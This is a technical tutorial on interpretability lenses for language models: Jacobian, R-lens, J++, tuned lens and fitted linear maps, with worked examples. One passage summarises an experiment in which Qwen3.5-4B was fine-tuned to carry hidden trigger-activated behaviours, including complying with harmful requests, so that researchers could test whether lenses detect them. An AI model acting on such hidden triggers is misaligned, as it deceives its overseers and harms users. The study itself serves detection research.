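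Comparing ranks instead of scores raises a further problem, because a perturbation could move a token up by thousands of places and still leave it far from the top. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked how highly the lens ranked the words of a model's response just before the response began. In the late layers of a Qwen model, the average word ranked above 63.5% of the vocabulary, compared with 50% by chance, but only 1.4% of the words were in the top 50.

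A J-lens vector can also serve as the injected vector. The experimenter adds w(y), scaled to a chosen length, at the source layer and reads D at each later layer with that layer's own vector for the same token. Using a separate vector for each layer avoids the main weakness of the identity readout.

If we used the prompt's own Jacobians instead of averages, and v were very small, summing w(y)·D over all positions would give the same number at every layer, because each sum would predict the same final effect from a different starting point. A flat curve therefore means that the predicted effect of D is the same as it was at the source, even though D itself may have changed. With the averaged lens, a falling curve suggests that the layers in between passed on less of the change than they do in a typical context, or that the change was too large for a linear prediction.

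The position where one measures an effect also matters. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model named lightning at the point in its reply where it had to say what it detected, but not before. Someone who measured the output only before that point would have concluded that the injection had no effect.

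The standard lens describes how a change at each layer affects the target layer. To find where an injected direction points at an intermediate reading layer, the experimenter can run the same fitting loop with that layer as the target.

### Why the length of Jv is not a gain

For an injected vector v, the ratio ‖J(l)v‖ / ‖v‖ depends heavily on how the code averages over positions, so it is not necessarily the average gain between the source layer and the target. Gurnee and colleagues define J(l) as an expectation over source positions, later target positions and prompts. A reader could easily take this to mean an average over all pairs of positions, but their pseudocode sums over the target positions, as in the loop above.

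Consider a stretch of layers that leaves the stream unchanged. The derivative is the identity matrix I when the source and target positions are the same, and zero otherwise. In a text of T tokens there are T(T+1)/2 pairs in which the target is not earlier than the source, and in T of them the positions are the same. The average over all pairs is therefore

T / (T(T+1)/2) × I = 2/(T+1) × I

For T = 128 the factor is 2/129, or about 0.0155, so a vector of length 10 seems to shrink to length 0.155 even though the layers did not change it. *JLence* averages over pairs, and its matrices have exactly this factor on the diagonal in the last-layer test. Summing over targets and averaging over sources gives the identity, as expected.

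A third option averages over each source position's own targets before averaging over sources. Layers that leave the residual stream unchanged then give a factor of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)/T, or about 0.042 for 128 tokens. This option also gives more weight to late source positions because they have fewer targets. Du and colleagues warn that a uniform average over pairs changes the weights of the source positions, but this third option is the one that does so. A uniform average over pairs just multiplies the matrix by a constant when all prompts have the same length, and gives shorter prompts more weight when lengths vary.

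Even the summed version doesn't measure gain. For example, if a single attention head copies the stream unchanged and its attention weights are held fixed, J equals 2I however the head distributes its attention. The weights at each position add up to 1, so they total T over the whole text and average 1 over the T source positions, and the skip connection adds another 1. The lens therefore shows a change doubling, but in the network most of the added part may be spread thinly over many later tokens. If attention is even, a change at position 100 grows by only 1% at its own position. Averaging over prompts distorts the length further, because opposing effects partly cancel.

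A constant factor doesn't change token rankings, because it multiplies every score equally and the final normalisation removes it. It doesn't change cosines either. But when T = 128, J-lens vectors from the pair-averaged version are 64.5 times shorter than those from the summed version, so the size of the injection from adding "5 times the J-lens vector" depends on which version is used. Scaling the vector to a fraction of the residual stream's norm avoids this problem. The gain itself has to be measured from the paired run.

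### Breaking a vector into a few tokens

The top-scoring tokens often include several near-synonyms. Suppose the J-lens vectors for "big", "large" and "red" are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and D is (1, 0, 0.8). Their scores, which are dot products with D, are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, so the top two tokens are "big" and "large", although D is the "big" vector plus 0.8 times the "red" vector.

Sparse decomposition deals with this by looking for a few J-lens vectors that add up to D:

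minimise ‖D − Σ β(y) w(y)‖², with every β(y) ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

Gurnee and colleagues solve this approximately by gradient pursuit. The algorithm picks the vector with the largest inner product with D, adjusts the coefficients, subtracts the weighted sum from D, and repeats the search on the remainder. In the example it first picks "big", which leaves (0, 0, 0.8), and then "red". They usually allow at most 25 vectors, about the number they found active at once in the middle layers. The limit is necessary because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so an unlimited set of J-lens vectors could typically reproduce any D exactly, and in many different ways. The solution need not be unique even with the limit.

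Because the coefficients can't be negative, the decomposition shows what a change adds but misses the tokens it suppresses. Decomposing −D as well will find those.

The decomposition should always be reported with the share of D's squared length that it explains, which may be small. For ordinary concept vectors in Sonnet 4.5, the 16 best J-lens vectors explained a median of only 6% to 7%. To test whether the rest matters, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and tried to make it name a different one. They swapped one concept for another using either only the part of each concept vector that J-lens vectors explain or only the remainder, at the same strength. Swapping the explained part brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the J-lens vectors themselves succeeded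 in 88%.

The 5% could come from later layers that turn the remainder back into J-lens directions. To test this, the researchers repeated the exchange while holding the stream's components along the relevant J-lens vectors at their unaltered values at every layer and position, and the effect fell to zero. This technique, called clamping, can test the route of any perturbation. If holding certain components fixed removes the effect, the effect must have passed through them. The result concerns what a model can report, which the lens was built to find, so the other 93% may well matter more for other kinds of behaviour.

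### Swapping two tokens

A coordinate swap replaces one concept with another and leaves the rest of the stream alone. Put the J-lens vectors for the two tokens, w(a) and w(b), side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Then compute

c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the amounts of w(a) and w(b) that together best reproduce h, and σ exchanges the two amounts. Take w(a) = (1, 0, 0), w(b) = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.3, 0.4, 5). The first two entries of h are 2 w(a) + 0.5 w(b), so c = (2, 0.5). After the swap they are 0.5 w(a) + 2 w(b), and h′ = (1.7, 1.6, 5). Inner products would have given 2.3 and 1.7 instead of 2 and 0.5, because the two vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap.

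Multiplying out the formula shows what perturbation the swap makes:

D = (c(a) − c(b)) (w(b) − w(a))

The swap changes the stream along the same direction on every prompt, up to sign, but the size of the change depends on how much more of the first concept than the second the stream contains. If the first concept is barely present, the swap has almost no effect, and if the second is stronger, the swap pushes the stream toward the first concept instead of the second.

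This agrees with where the swaps failed. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for a fact about them, such as a country's capital. The answer changed to match the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the edit. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had only a weak J-lens reading. Experiments that compare prompts therefore have to report the length of D at the source with every success rate.

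Swaps can also show when the network uses a concept. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector in the prompt about webs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. If the concept swap worked only because the spider vector contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

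These experiments applied the swap at every token and usually across a band of layers. Inside the band, D reflects repeated edits as well as propagation. To measure propagation alone, the experimenter should make the swap once, at one layer and position, and read D after that.

A swap also needs a control with a closely related concept. *JLence* swapped France for China in smaller open models, then applied the same edit to prompts about Germany. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answers about Germany held, and the probability of Beijing as its capital was only about 0.005. In Gemma-2-9b-it, that probability reached 0.72. The edit to Gemma had replaced something more like "European country" than "France", which prompts about France alone would not have revealed.

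## What averaging keeps and loses, and the lenses built to correct it

Suppose two directions, A and B, both move the output along a single axis. A small push along A moves the output by +3 in one context and −3 in another, while an equal push along B moves it by +1 in both. The average response is 0 for A and +1 for B, so a lens averaged over these contexts detects B but misses A, even though A's effect is three times as large in each context.

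A typical Jacobian lens averages over about a hundred thousand source positions and also combines the effects on all later positions, so responses can cancel between contexts or between tokens.

### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow and colleagues split the lens's response to a direction into three factors. Write K(c, τ) for the Jacobian from the source layer at one position to the last layer τ tokens later, in context c. For a direction v of length 1, the factors are:

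- **Magnitude**, a: the average length of K(c, τ)v over all contexts and lags τ.
- **Lag coherence**, ρ_lag: average K(c, τ)v over lags within each context, take the lengths of the results, average those lengths over contexts, and divide by a.
- **Context coherence**, ρ_ctx: the length of the average of K(c, τ)v over all lags and contexts, divided by the average length from the previous step.

When the three are multiplied, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving

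‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_lag × ρ_ctx

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because the average of several vectors is never longer than their average length. Take a direction with these responses along one axis:

| | Next token | Token after that | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | +4 | +2 | +3 |
| Context 2 | −3 | +1 | −1 |

The magnitude is (4 + 2 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The lag averages have lengths 3 and 1, with a mean of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average over everything is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The product of all three is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the lens shows 1/2.5 = 40% of the typical effect.

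This version of the lens starts at the next token, while the standard one also includes the source position. The skip connections carry an identical copy of v at the source position in every context, so it never cancels in the average. The standard lens should therefore lose somewhat less than these factors suggest.

The magnitude is closely related to the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a small disturbance grows in a changing system such as the weather. If a disturbance grows from length 1 to length 8 over three layers, it doubles at each layer on average, and its exponent is (ln 8)/3, or about 0.69 per layer. Ostrow and colleagues treat depth as time and token position as space. The lens gives more weight to disturbances that grow with depth, change slowly from token to token and behave alike in every text. For example, a document's topic changes slowly, while word class changes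 at almost every token.

Averaging also distorts the gains, which is a concern for the effective ranks that Fernando and Guitchounts reported. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models and found that the gains and directions of the mean Jacobian could differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. The singular values of a fitted lens are therefore a poor guide to the gain on any one prompt.

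### Tests on open models and a toy task

The open models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. The researchers fitted a lens from the middle block to the last on 512 Wikipedia articles, took its 50 strongest input directions, and measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three factors fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, and the lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. Directions chosen by other methods, such as the ones in which the stream varies most, showed much less order.

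Part of this result follows from the definition, because the strongest directions of a matrix have the largest ‖Jv‖ and so the largest product of the three factors. But the definition doesn't imply that each factor falls separately, or that the order holds on other kinds of text. The test covered only one source layer per model and one fitting dataset.

The toy task let the researchers change one factor at a time. Three hidden variables each move around a ring of states, and each token reveals either their states or nothing, so a good predictor has to remember them. The Bayes filter formula gives the best possible predictions, and its Jacobian lens can be calculated exactly. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on the same sequences and checked whether the lens ranked the variables as the formula predicts.

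| Property varied | Factor it changes | Ranking in the trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| how long a state persists | magnitude | as predicted in every training run |
| how fast a state moves around its ring | lag coherence | as predicted in every run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second |
| how often a visible key flips the displayed state | context coherence | as predicted, but noisier |

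The last row recreates direction A. If the key flips the state half the time, the same displayed state pushes the prediction in opposite directions under the two keys. The Bayes filter relies on the displayed state under both keys, but its lens gives this variable a weight of zero.

In the transformers, the same variable had a context coherence well above zero. The transformers may have combined the displayed state with the key, leaving the true state in the stream, where its effect no longer depends on the key. If so, a concept could be unreadable at one layer and readable at the next even though the model relies on it no more than before.

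### What a blank reading means for a perturbation

A blank lens reading therefore doesn't show that a change has no effect. The change may have shrunk, or its effect may vary from token to token or depend on the text. The change may also be large and consistent but lie along directions that favour no particular token.

Paired runs can separate these cases without Jacobians. The experimenter injects the same v into many prompts, records D at the last layer for a range of later positions, and uses D/‖v‖ in place of K(c, τ)v in the three formulas. This also works when the injection is too large for a derivative to predict its effect. When context coherence is low, the experimenter needs Jacobians computed on the individual prompts.

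In a small sample, context coherence is above zero even when the responses are unrelated. If n prompts produce equally long responses in unrelated directions, their average has about 1/√n of that length. With 50 prompts, chance alone would produce a coherence of about 0.14.

Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for effects that vary between tokens. Suppose a push changes the output by −1, +1, −1 and +1 at the next four tokens. The plain average is 0, but flipping the sign at every other token before averaging gives a response of length 1. Their ω-J-lens generalizes this by multiplying the response τ tokens later by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, where ω is a rotation in radians per token. Setting ω to 0 gives the ordinary average, π picks out effects that reverse at every token, and π/2 picks out cycles of four tokens.

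In the toy task, each lens responded most to the variable that rotated at the matching speed. The researchers suggest using high values of ω to study syntax, but they showed this selectivity only on the toy task. These lenses also can't recover a response whose sign depends on the text, because they still average over contexts.

### The lens as a best linear prediction

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the lens differently. Suppose we fit a linear formula that predicts y, the average of the present and later final-layer states, from the current stream h. The least-squares slope is Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, where Cov is the covariance. If h is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and y is a smooth function of h, then by Stein's lemma this slope equals the average derivative of y. The Jacobian lens would then be the best linear prediction of what the model is about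 to represent.

The Gaussian condition matters because the average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ without it. For example, if y = h³, the derivative is 3h². When h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. When h is only ever −1 or +1, the average derivative is still 3, but the slope is 1 because y equals h at both points.

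Ostrow and colleagues object that real residual streams are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the equality is exact only in the Gaussian case and derive a formula for the gap. In Qwen3-8B, they find that the error shrinks as the source layer gets closer to the target layer, so the objection is strongest for early layers.

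Another problem with the argument is that the final states also depend on the streams at other positions, which the Jacobian holds fixed and a regression on h alone does not. Even with perfectly Gaussian streams, the average Jacobian would match a regression that included those other streams, rather than one on h alone. Holding the other streams fixed is an advantage for a perturbation study, because an injection also changes the stream at only one position at that layer.

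### Keeping only the most sensitive position pairs

Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly each source position affects each target position, using the squared size of the Jacobian between them. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, and this concentration increased in later layers. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour. Others involved positions that affected many later tokens or were affected by many earlier ones.

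They then fitted lenses to only the strongest pairs. On six kinds of task, they counted the combinations of layer and position where a known but unspoken concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens.

| Position pairs kept | Average over six tasks | Multi-step questions only |
|---|---|---|
| all | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| strongest 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 |
| strongest 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 |
| strongest 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 |
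| strongest 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 |
| same position only | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| all except same position | 15.02 | 16.75 |

Keeping 10% to 20% of the pairs raised the average by almost a fifth. Multi-step questions were the exception, gaining nothing from the filter and doing marginally best when the same-position pairs were left out. The improvement was found in one model, using 200 fitting texts, and the researchers describe the work as still in progress.

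The filter selects pairs by the size of their Jacobians, regardless of whether those Jacobians agree, which may be why keeping only the top 1% did worse than keeping every pair. A filtered lens will also tend to overstate the effect of an injection at an ordinary position, because it describes the places where the network is most sensitive.

### The R-lens: changing the backward pass

Jacobian lenses often give incoherent tokens in early layers. One explanation is that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Another is that noise builds up as backpropagation passes through dozens of layers. The R-lens tests the second explanation by averaging over the same texts but simplifying the backward pass, with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing an output among its inputs:

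- In each normalisation of the residual stream, it holds the divisor constant.
- In each MLP's activation function, which multiplies x by a factor that depends on x, it holds the factor constant.
- Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, it gives each branch half of its ordinary derivative.

The R-lens doesn't change the forward pass or the derivatives of attention. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, it also treats the routing weights as constants.

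Suppose the two branches have values 2 and 3, so their product is 6. Multiplying each value by its ordinary derivative and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which counts the product twice. Halving the derivatives gives 6, which is the total needed when dividing the output between the branches. But if both branches grow by 10%, the product rises by 1.26. The ordinary derivatives predict a rise of 1.2, while the halved ones predict only 0.6.

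The R-lens coefficients are therefore no longer true derivatives. Like Golden's detached Jacobians, they describe how an existing output divides among its inputs and would fail a finite-difference check. An experimenter can use the R-lens to identify what a change contains, but not to predict the size of its effect.

One test of the R-lens was whether an unspoken concept appeared among its top ten tokens at a given layer. The test used multi-step questions, translation, rhymes, misspellings and passages that hint at a concept. The R-lens beat the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest ordinary transformer and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, where it had no advantage. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

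Concepts often appeared many layers earlier with the R-lens than with the Jacobian lens. In a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of 14. In one about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of 20. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens readings were also closer to the layers where trained probes can identify such concepts.

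An early reading could still be an association that the model never uses. To check, the developers removed the direction of the unspoken concept at one token in each of 30 multi-step questions and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers.

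The advantage may be somewhat overstated because, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the documentation for a set of released lens files, some models' files use whichever version of the rules gave the best readings for that model. The standard Jacobian lens has no comparable rules to tune.

### The J++ lens: discarding noisy contexts

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, start from the observation that some source positions contribute very noisy gradients, which the Jacobian lens weights as heavily as the rest. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits one Jacobian to each cluster, and combines these with learned weights:

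J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₑJₑ

In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readouts. The lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. It is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the Jacobian lens without other changes. In the update's tests, it revealed the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though the update is a preliminary report.

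According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the J++ lens has eight clusters per layer, and training adjusts their weights until the lens's output matches a known intermediate step, such as "heart" for the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" Because a weight can be negative, the lens can give a smaller response than any of the clusters. For example, if a push produces responses of 1 and 3 in two clusters with weights of 1 and −0.2, the lens gives 0.4. The J++ lens, like the R-lens, therefore can't be used to measure gain.

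The same paper tests the lenses on something close to a difference vector. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to behave in hidden ways when a trigger appears, then averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on ordinary text. This difference comes from altered weights rather than an injection, but a lens reads it the same way. The researchers recorded how highly each lens ranked words that reveal the hidden behaviour, with 1 as the best rank.

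| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++ lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| brings up whales after a code word | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| brings up whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 |
| criticises one public figure | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |
| complies with harmful requests | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |

The newer lenses helped greatly in the first case, made little difference in the next two, and did worse than the logit lens in the last. Each behaviour comes from a single training run, so small differences in rank mean little. Still, a lens that works better on ordinary activations won't necessarily work better on differences between activations.

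### Looped transformers: when the architecture limits the lens

A looped transformer passes its residual stream through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) fits lenses to two such models, treating each pass through a layer as a separate layer. Ouro-2.6B applies a stack of 48 layers four times and is trained so that the unembedding can directly read the stream at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 applies a core of four layers 16 times in these experiments, feeding the encoded input back in each time. The paper compares both with an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B.

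In all three models, the averaged Jacobian shrank with distance because the responses of different prompts increasingly pointed in different directions, though a few meaningful directions could still survive. The researchers gave the models a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and tested whether "Italy" was still readable after the lens carried the stream from one layer to another.

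| Path | Layers crossed | Overall match (cosine) | "Italy" readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, from one loop to the next | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The path between loops had a better overall match than the one through Qwen, but it did not carry the concept across. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which they say makes each loop convert its conclusions into a form close to output tokens. The next loop then encodes them again nonlinearly, which no single linear map can reproduce. "Italy" was present on both sides of the boundary, so the model had the information and the lens failed to carry it. The comparison uses only one riddle, but a lens aimed at the final layer also showed little except punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of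 each loop found meaningful content from the second loop on.

Huginn's lenses worked over only about two passes through the core, or eight layers. The model itself retained information for a similarly short span. When the researchers stopped feeding the input back in from pass 8, the rank of the hidden answer worsened from about 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about 40,000. The answer normally remains readable through all 16 passes because the network keeps recomputing it from the input.

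The distance from the reading layer to the target can also create false trends. When Wang and Reid placed lens targets after only some of Huginn's passes, concepts seemed to accumulate with depth. With a target after every pass, the number of concepts was roughly flat until the final layers. If the reading of D changes with depth, an experimenter should therefore repeat it with a nearer target, at the same distance from each reading layer. In Ouro, the experimenter also has to check the length of D, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content and the change may fade.

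A related shortcut is to multiply the averaged Jacobians for two stretches of layers instead of fitting one for the whole distance. Suppose both stretches reverse a direction on the same half of the prompts and leave it unchanged on the other half. Each average is 0 for that direction, so their product is 0, but the full path always leaves the direction unchanged because the two reversals cancel. Wang and Reid compared the product with the directly fitted matrix and found a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00 in Ouro when they split the path at the end of a loop, 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen, and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn. The product is therefore safe to use only where a test shows that it closely matches the directly fitted matrix.

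### Mamba models: a second place to look

Each layer of a Mamba model uses a recurrent state in place of attention. The layer updates this state at every token and carries it forward, so information from one token can reach a later one without passing through the residual stream at any position between them. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted a second Jacobian lens from the recurrent state to the final residual stream. Both lenses produce vectors in the same space, so their outputs can be added before the unembedding.

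Each lens received a score from 0 to 1 for how highly it ranked known intermediate concepts. In Mamba-2, the state lens beat the residual lens on all six kinds of task. It scored 0.795 against 0.460 on the order of arithmetic operations, and 0.706 against 0.303 on misspellings. On multi-step questions, the residual lens scored 0.475, the state lens 0.557 and a combination of the two 0.679. Scrambling the state's coordinates lowered the combined score to 0.431, so the gain depended on what the state contained. Simply adding the two readings beat the residual lens on at least five of the six tasks in all four Mamba models.

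The recurrent state has one advantage over the residual stream, which is that it summarises all the text so far, while the residual stream belongs to a single token. After a perturbation, the difference vector could fall to zero in the residual stream at every position after the source while the altered state still carried the change forward to affect a later token. Comparing paired runs of a Mamba model therefore requires subtracting the recurrent states as well as the residual streams.

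## Linear maps fitted to recorded activations

A linear map between two layers can also be estimated from recorded data, without computing derivatives. The experimenter runs the unaltered model on many texts, stores the residual stream at both layers, and fits a matrix that predicts the later stream from the earlier one. If the matrix captures what the layers do, multiplying it by an injected vector v should give the difference D at the reading layer.

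### Fitting the map

Each recorded token supplies one pair, the stream at layer l and the stream at layer m. The fit looks for a matrix A and a constant vector b that

minimise Σ ‖h(m) − A h(l) − b‖² + λ‖A‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs and ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With λ above zero it is ridge regression, which keeps weights small where the data say little about them. In a paired run, b is the same on both sides and cancels, so the predicted difference is Av.

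In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted linear maps, with no constant term or regularization penalty, between every pair of layers in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They fitted the maps to activations from one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and scored them on 3,000 other sentences by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the target's variance. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than the target's mean, and negative for anything worse.

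The fitted maps performed better than the identity throughout both networks. In BERT, the identity failed between most layers. In GPT-2, the experimenters also mapped each layer to the last one and applied the unembedding. Up to layer 44, this produced the model's own top token over 20 percentage points more often than applying the unembedding directly to the unmapped stream.

A full matrix for a stream of 1,600 numbers has 2.56 million weights, so it has to be scored on texts that were not used to fit it. Limiting the matrix's rank reduces the number of weights. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the stream through a bottleneck of 1% of its width, which here would be 16 numbers and require only 51,200 weights. The bottleneck discards any part of the perturbation v outside the 16 directions that the first matrix keeps. For a random v, that is about 99% of its squared length.

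### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is a fitted map from a layer to the output. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a correction to the logit lens. A learned constant b offsets the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens, and a learned matrix A allows for the drift of directions between layers:

tuned lens(h) = U N(A h + b)

The lens uses the model's own unembedding. Learning a separate one for each layer would take far more weights, and in experiments, training was slower and the results were often worse.

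Training uses ordinary text and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's next-token probabilities and the model's final ones. It never compares Ah + b with a later stream. Each A starts as the identity and is trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses takes under an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

Later work found that this objective is better suited to prediction than to tracing a computation. Training rewards the lens for using anything in h that helps predict the output, whether or not the model uses it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* calls the objective correlational rather than causal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, one prompt required the model to think of Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, and Mars appeared only at lower ranks. Billa found that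 the tuned lens was also worse than the logit lens at picking the layer where steering works best in Gemma-2-2B.

*Verbalizable Representations* also reports that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix A was almost the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias b. Subtracting the readings from two paired runs cancels b, so in those layers the difference between tuned-lens readings should reveal little more than the difference between logit-lens readings.

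A linear map also can't reproduce what later MLPs do. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tested a lens that blocks information from earlier tokens after the chosen layer but keeps the model's own MLPs. In GPT-2-XL, this lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, while the tuned lens's loss didn't get that low even at the last layer. Imperfect training probably explains some of the gap, because little nonlinear computation remains so close to the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the tuned lens therefore makes an attention head look inactive if the head's output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Only an intervention on the model can distinguish such a head from one that has no effect.

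### Activation Transport Operators

A feature at a late layer may have been carried there by the residual stream or computed by a recent block. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, used fitted linear maps to separate the two cases in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Each map was a ridge regression that predicted a token's stream at layer 10 or 20 from the same token's stream up to ten layers earlier. They recorded activations for 250,000 tokens, used 60% for fitting, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

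They scored the maps one feature at a time, where a feature is a direction f from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder trained at the reading layer. For each feature, they computed the R² over tokens between the true reading, f·h(m), and the predicted one, f·(A h(l) + b). They kept about 5% of the 16,384 features, preferring coherent and influential ones, and scored each feature only on tokens where it was active. The score therefore measures how well a map predicts the strength of an active feature, but not whether it predicts that the feature is active.

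At layer 10, many features had an R² above 0.95 when the source was one or four layers back. Such features became rarer as the distance grew, and at layer 20 they were rarer even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers overwrite more.

A high R² suggests that the stream carried the feature linearly, and a low one suggests that later layers computed it afresh or transformed it nonlinearly. Both inferences can fail. If an attention head copies a feature from an earlier token, R² is low for a same-token map because its input excludes that token, even though the copying may be linear. R² can also be high for a feature that a late block computes afresh, if something else in the earlier stream predicts it. A paired run can check for this by removing Aᵀf, the direction the map uses to predict the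 feature, from the stream at the source layer. If the feature doesn't weaken, the map has found only a correlate of it.

**How close the maps come to the best linear prediction.** Szablewski and Masiak rescale both layers so that the stream varies equally in every direction. They then match directions in one layer with directions in the other so as to make the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on as high as possible. For a stream of d numbers, the best R² that any map of rank r can reach is

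ceiling(r) = (ρ₁² + … + ρᵣ²) / d

Transport efficiency is the fitted map's R² in the rescaled space divided by this ceiling. If d is 2 and the correlations are 1 and 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 at rank 1 and 0.625 at rank 2. A rank-2 map with an R² of 0.5 then has an efficiency of 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. Over one layer, efficiency rose almost in proportion to rank and approached its ceiling. Over seven or ten layers, it levelled off early and at lower values.

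The same correlations give an estimate of how many dimensions take part in linear transport:

dimension = (Σ ρᵢ²)² / Σ ρᵢ⁴

| Layers between source and reading layer 10 | Estimated dimension | Share of the stream's 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,291 | 56% |

The formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, regardless of how strong they are. If every ρ² were 0.1, the estimate would be the full 2,304, even though the best map would explain only a tenth of the variance. The last row therefore doesn't mean that 1,291 directions pass through ten layers intact.

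In the final test, they replaced the stream at layer 10 with the map's prediction and ran the remaining layers. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct tokens lower probabilities, and compared it with the damage from setting the stream to zero at the same positions, which they treated as the maximum. With 5 of 256 positions replaced, the ten-layer map did 7.1% of the maximum damage, and maps over fewer than five layers did under 1.2%. Giving the map a zero vector, which leaves only b, was about as harmful as zeroing the stream. The map's success therefore depended on its input from the source, unlike the tuned lens's success in early layers.

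With all positions replaced, the paper reports a degradation of at most 13.5%, which is probably more severe than it sounds. The maximum it gives for this case, 12.4529, is the natural logarithm of 256,000, the size of Gemma's vocabulary, and is therefore the log-perplexity of uniform guessing. The unedited model's log-perplexity is about 2.5. If 13.5% is a share of the gap between these two values, log-perplexity rises by about 1.3 and perplexity almost quadruples.

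These results all come from one model and two reading layers, and the maps follow only a single token. The replacement test also used ordinary text, so it doesn't show that A predicts the effect of an injected vector.

### Why a good fit can mispredict a perturbation

Suppose the stream has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the next layer copies the second, so y = x₂. Suppose also that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recorded text. Then any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights, so it splits the weight evenly between x₁ and x₂. The fitted map is y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, apart from a slight shrinkage, and its held-out R² is close to 1.

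| Injected change to (x₁, x₂) | Fitted map's prediction | True effect on y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

The fitted map is correct only when the injection keeps the two numbers equal, as they were in the data. Recording activations on more text of the same kind wouldn't help. The Jacobian is correct for all three rows because it is derived from the layer's computation.

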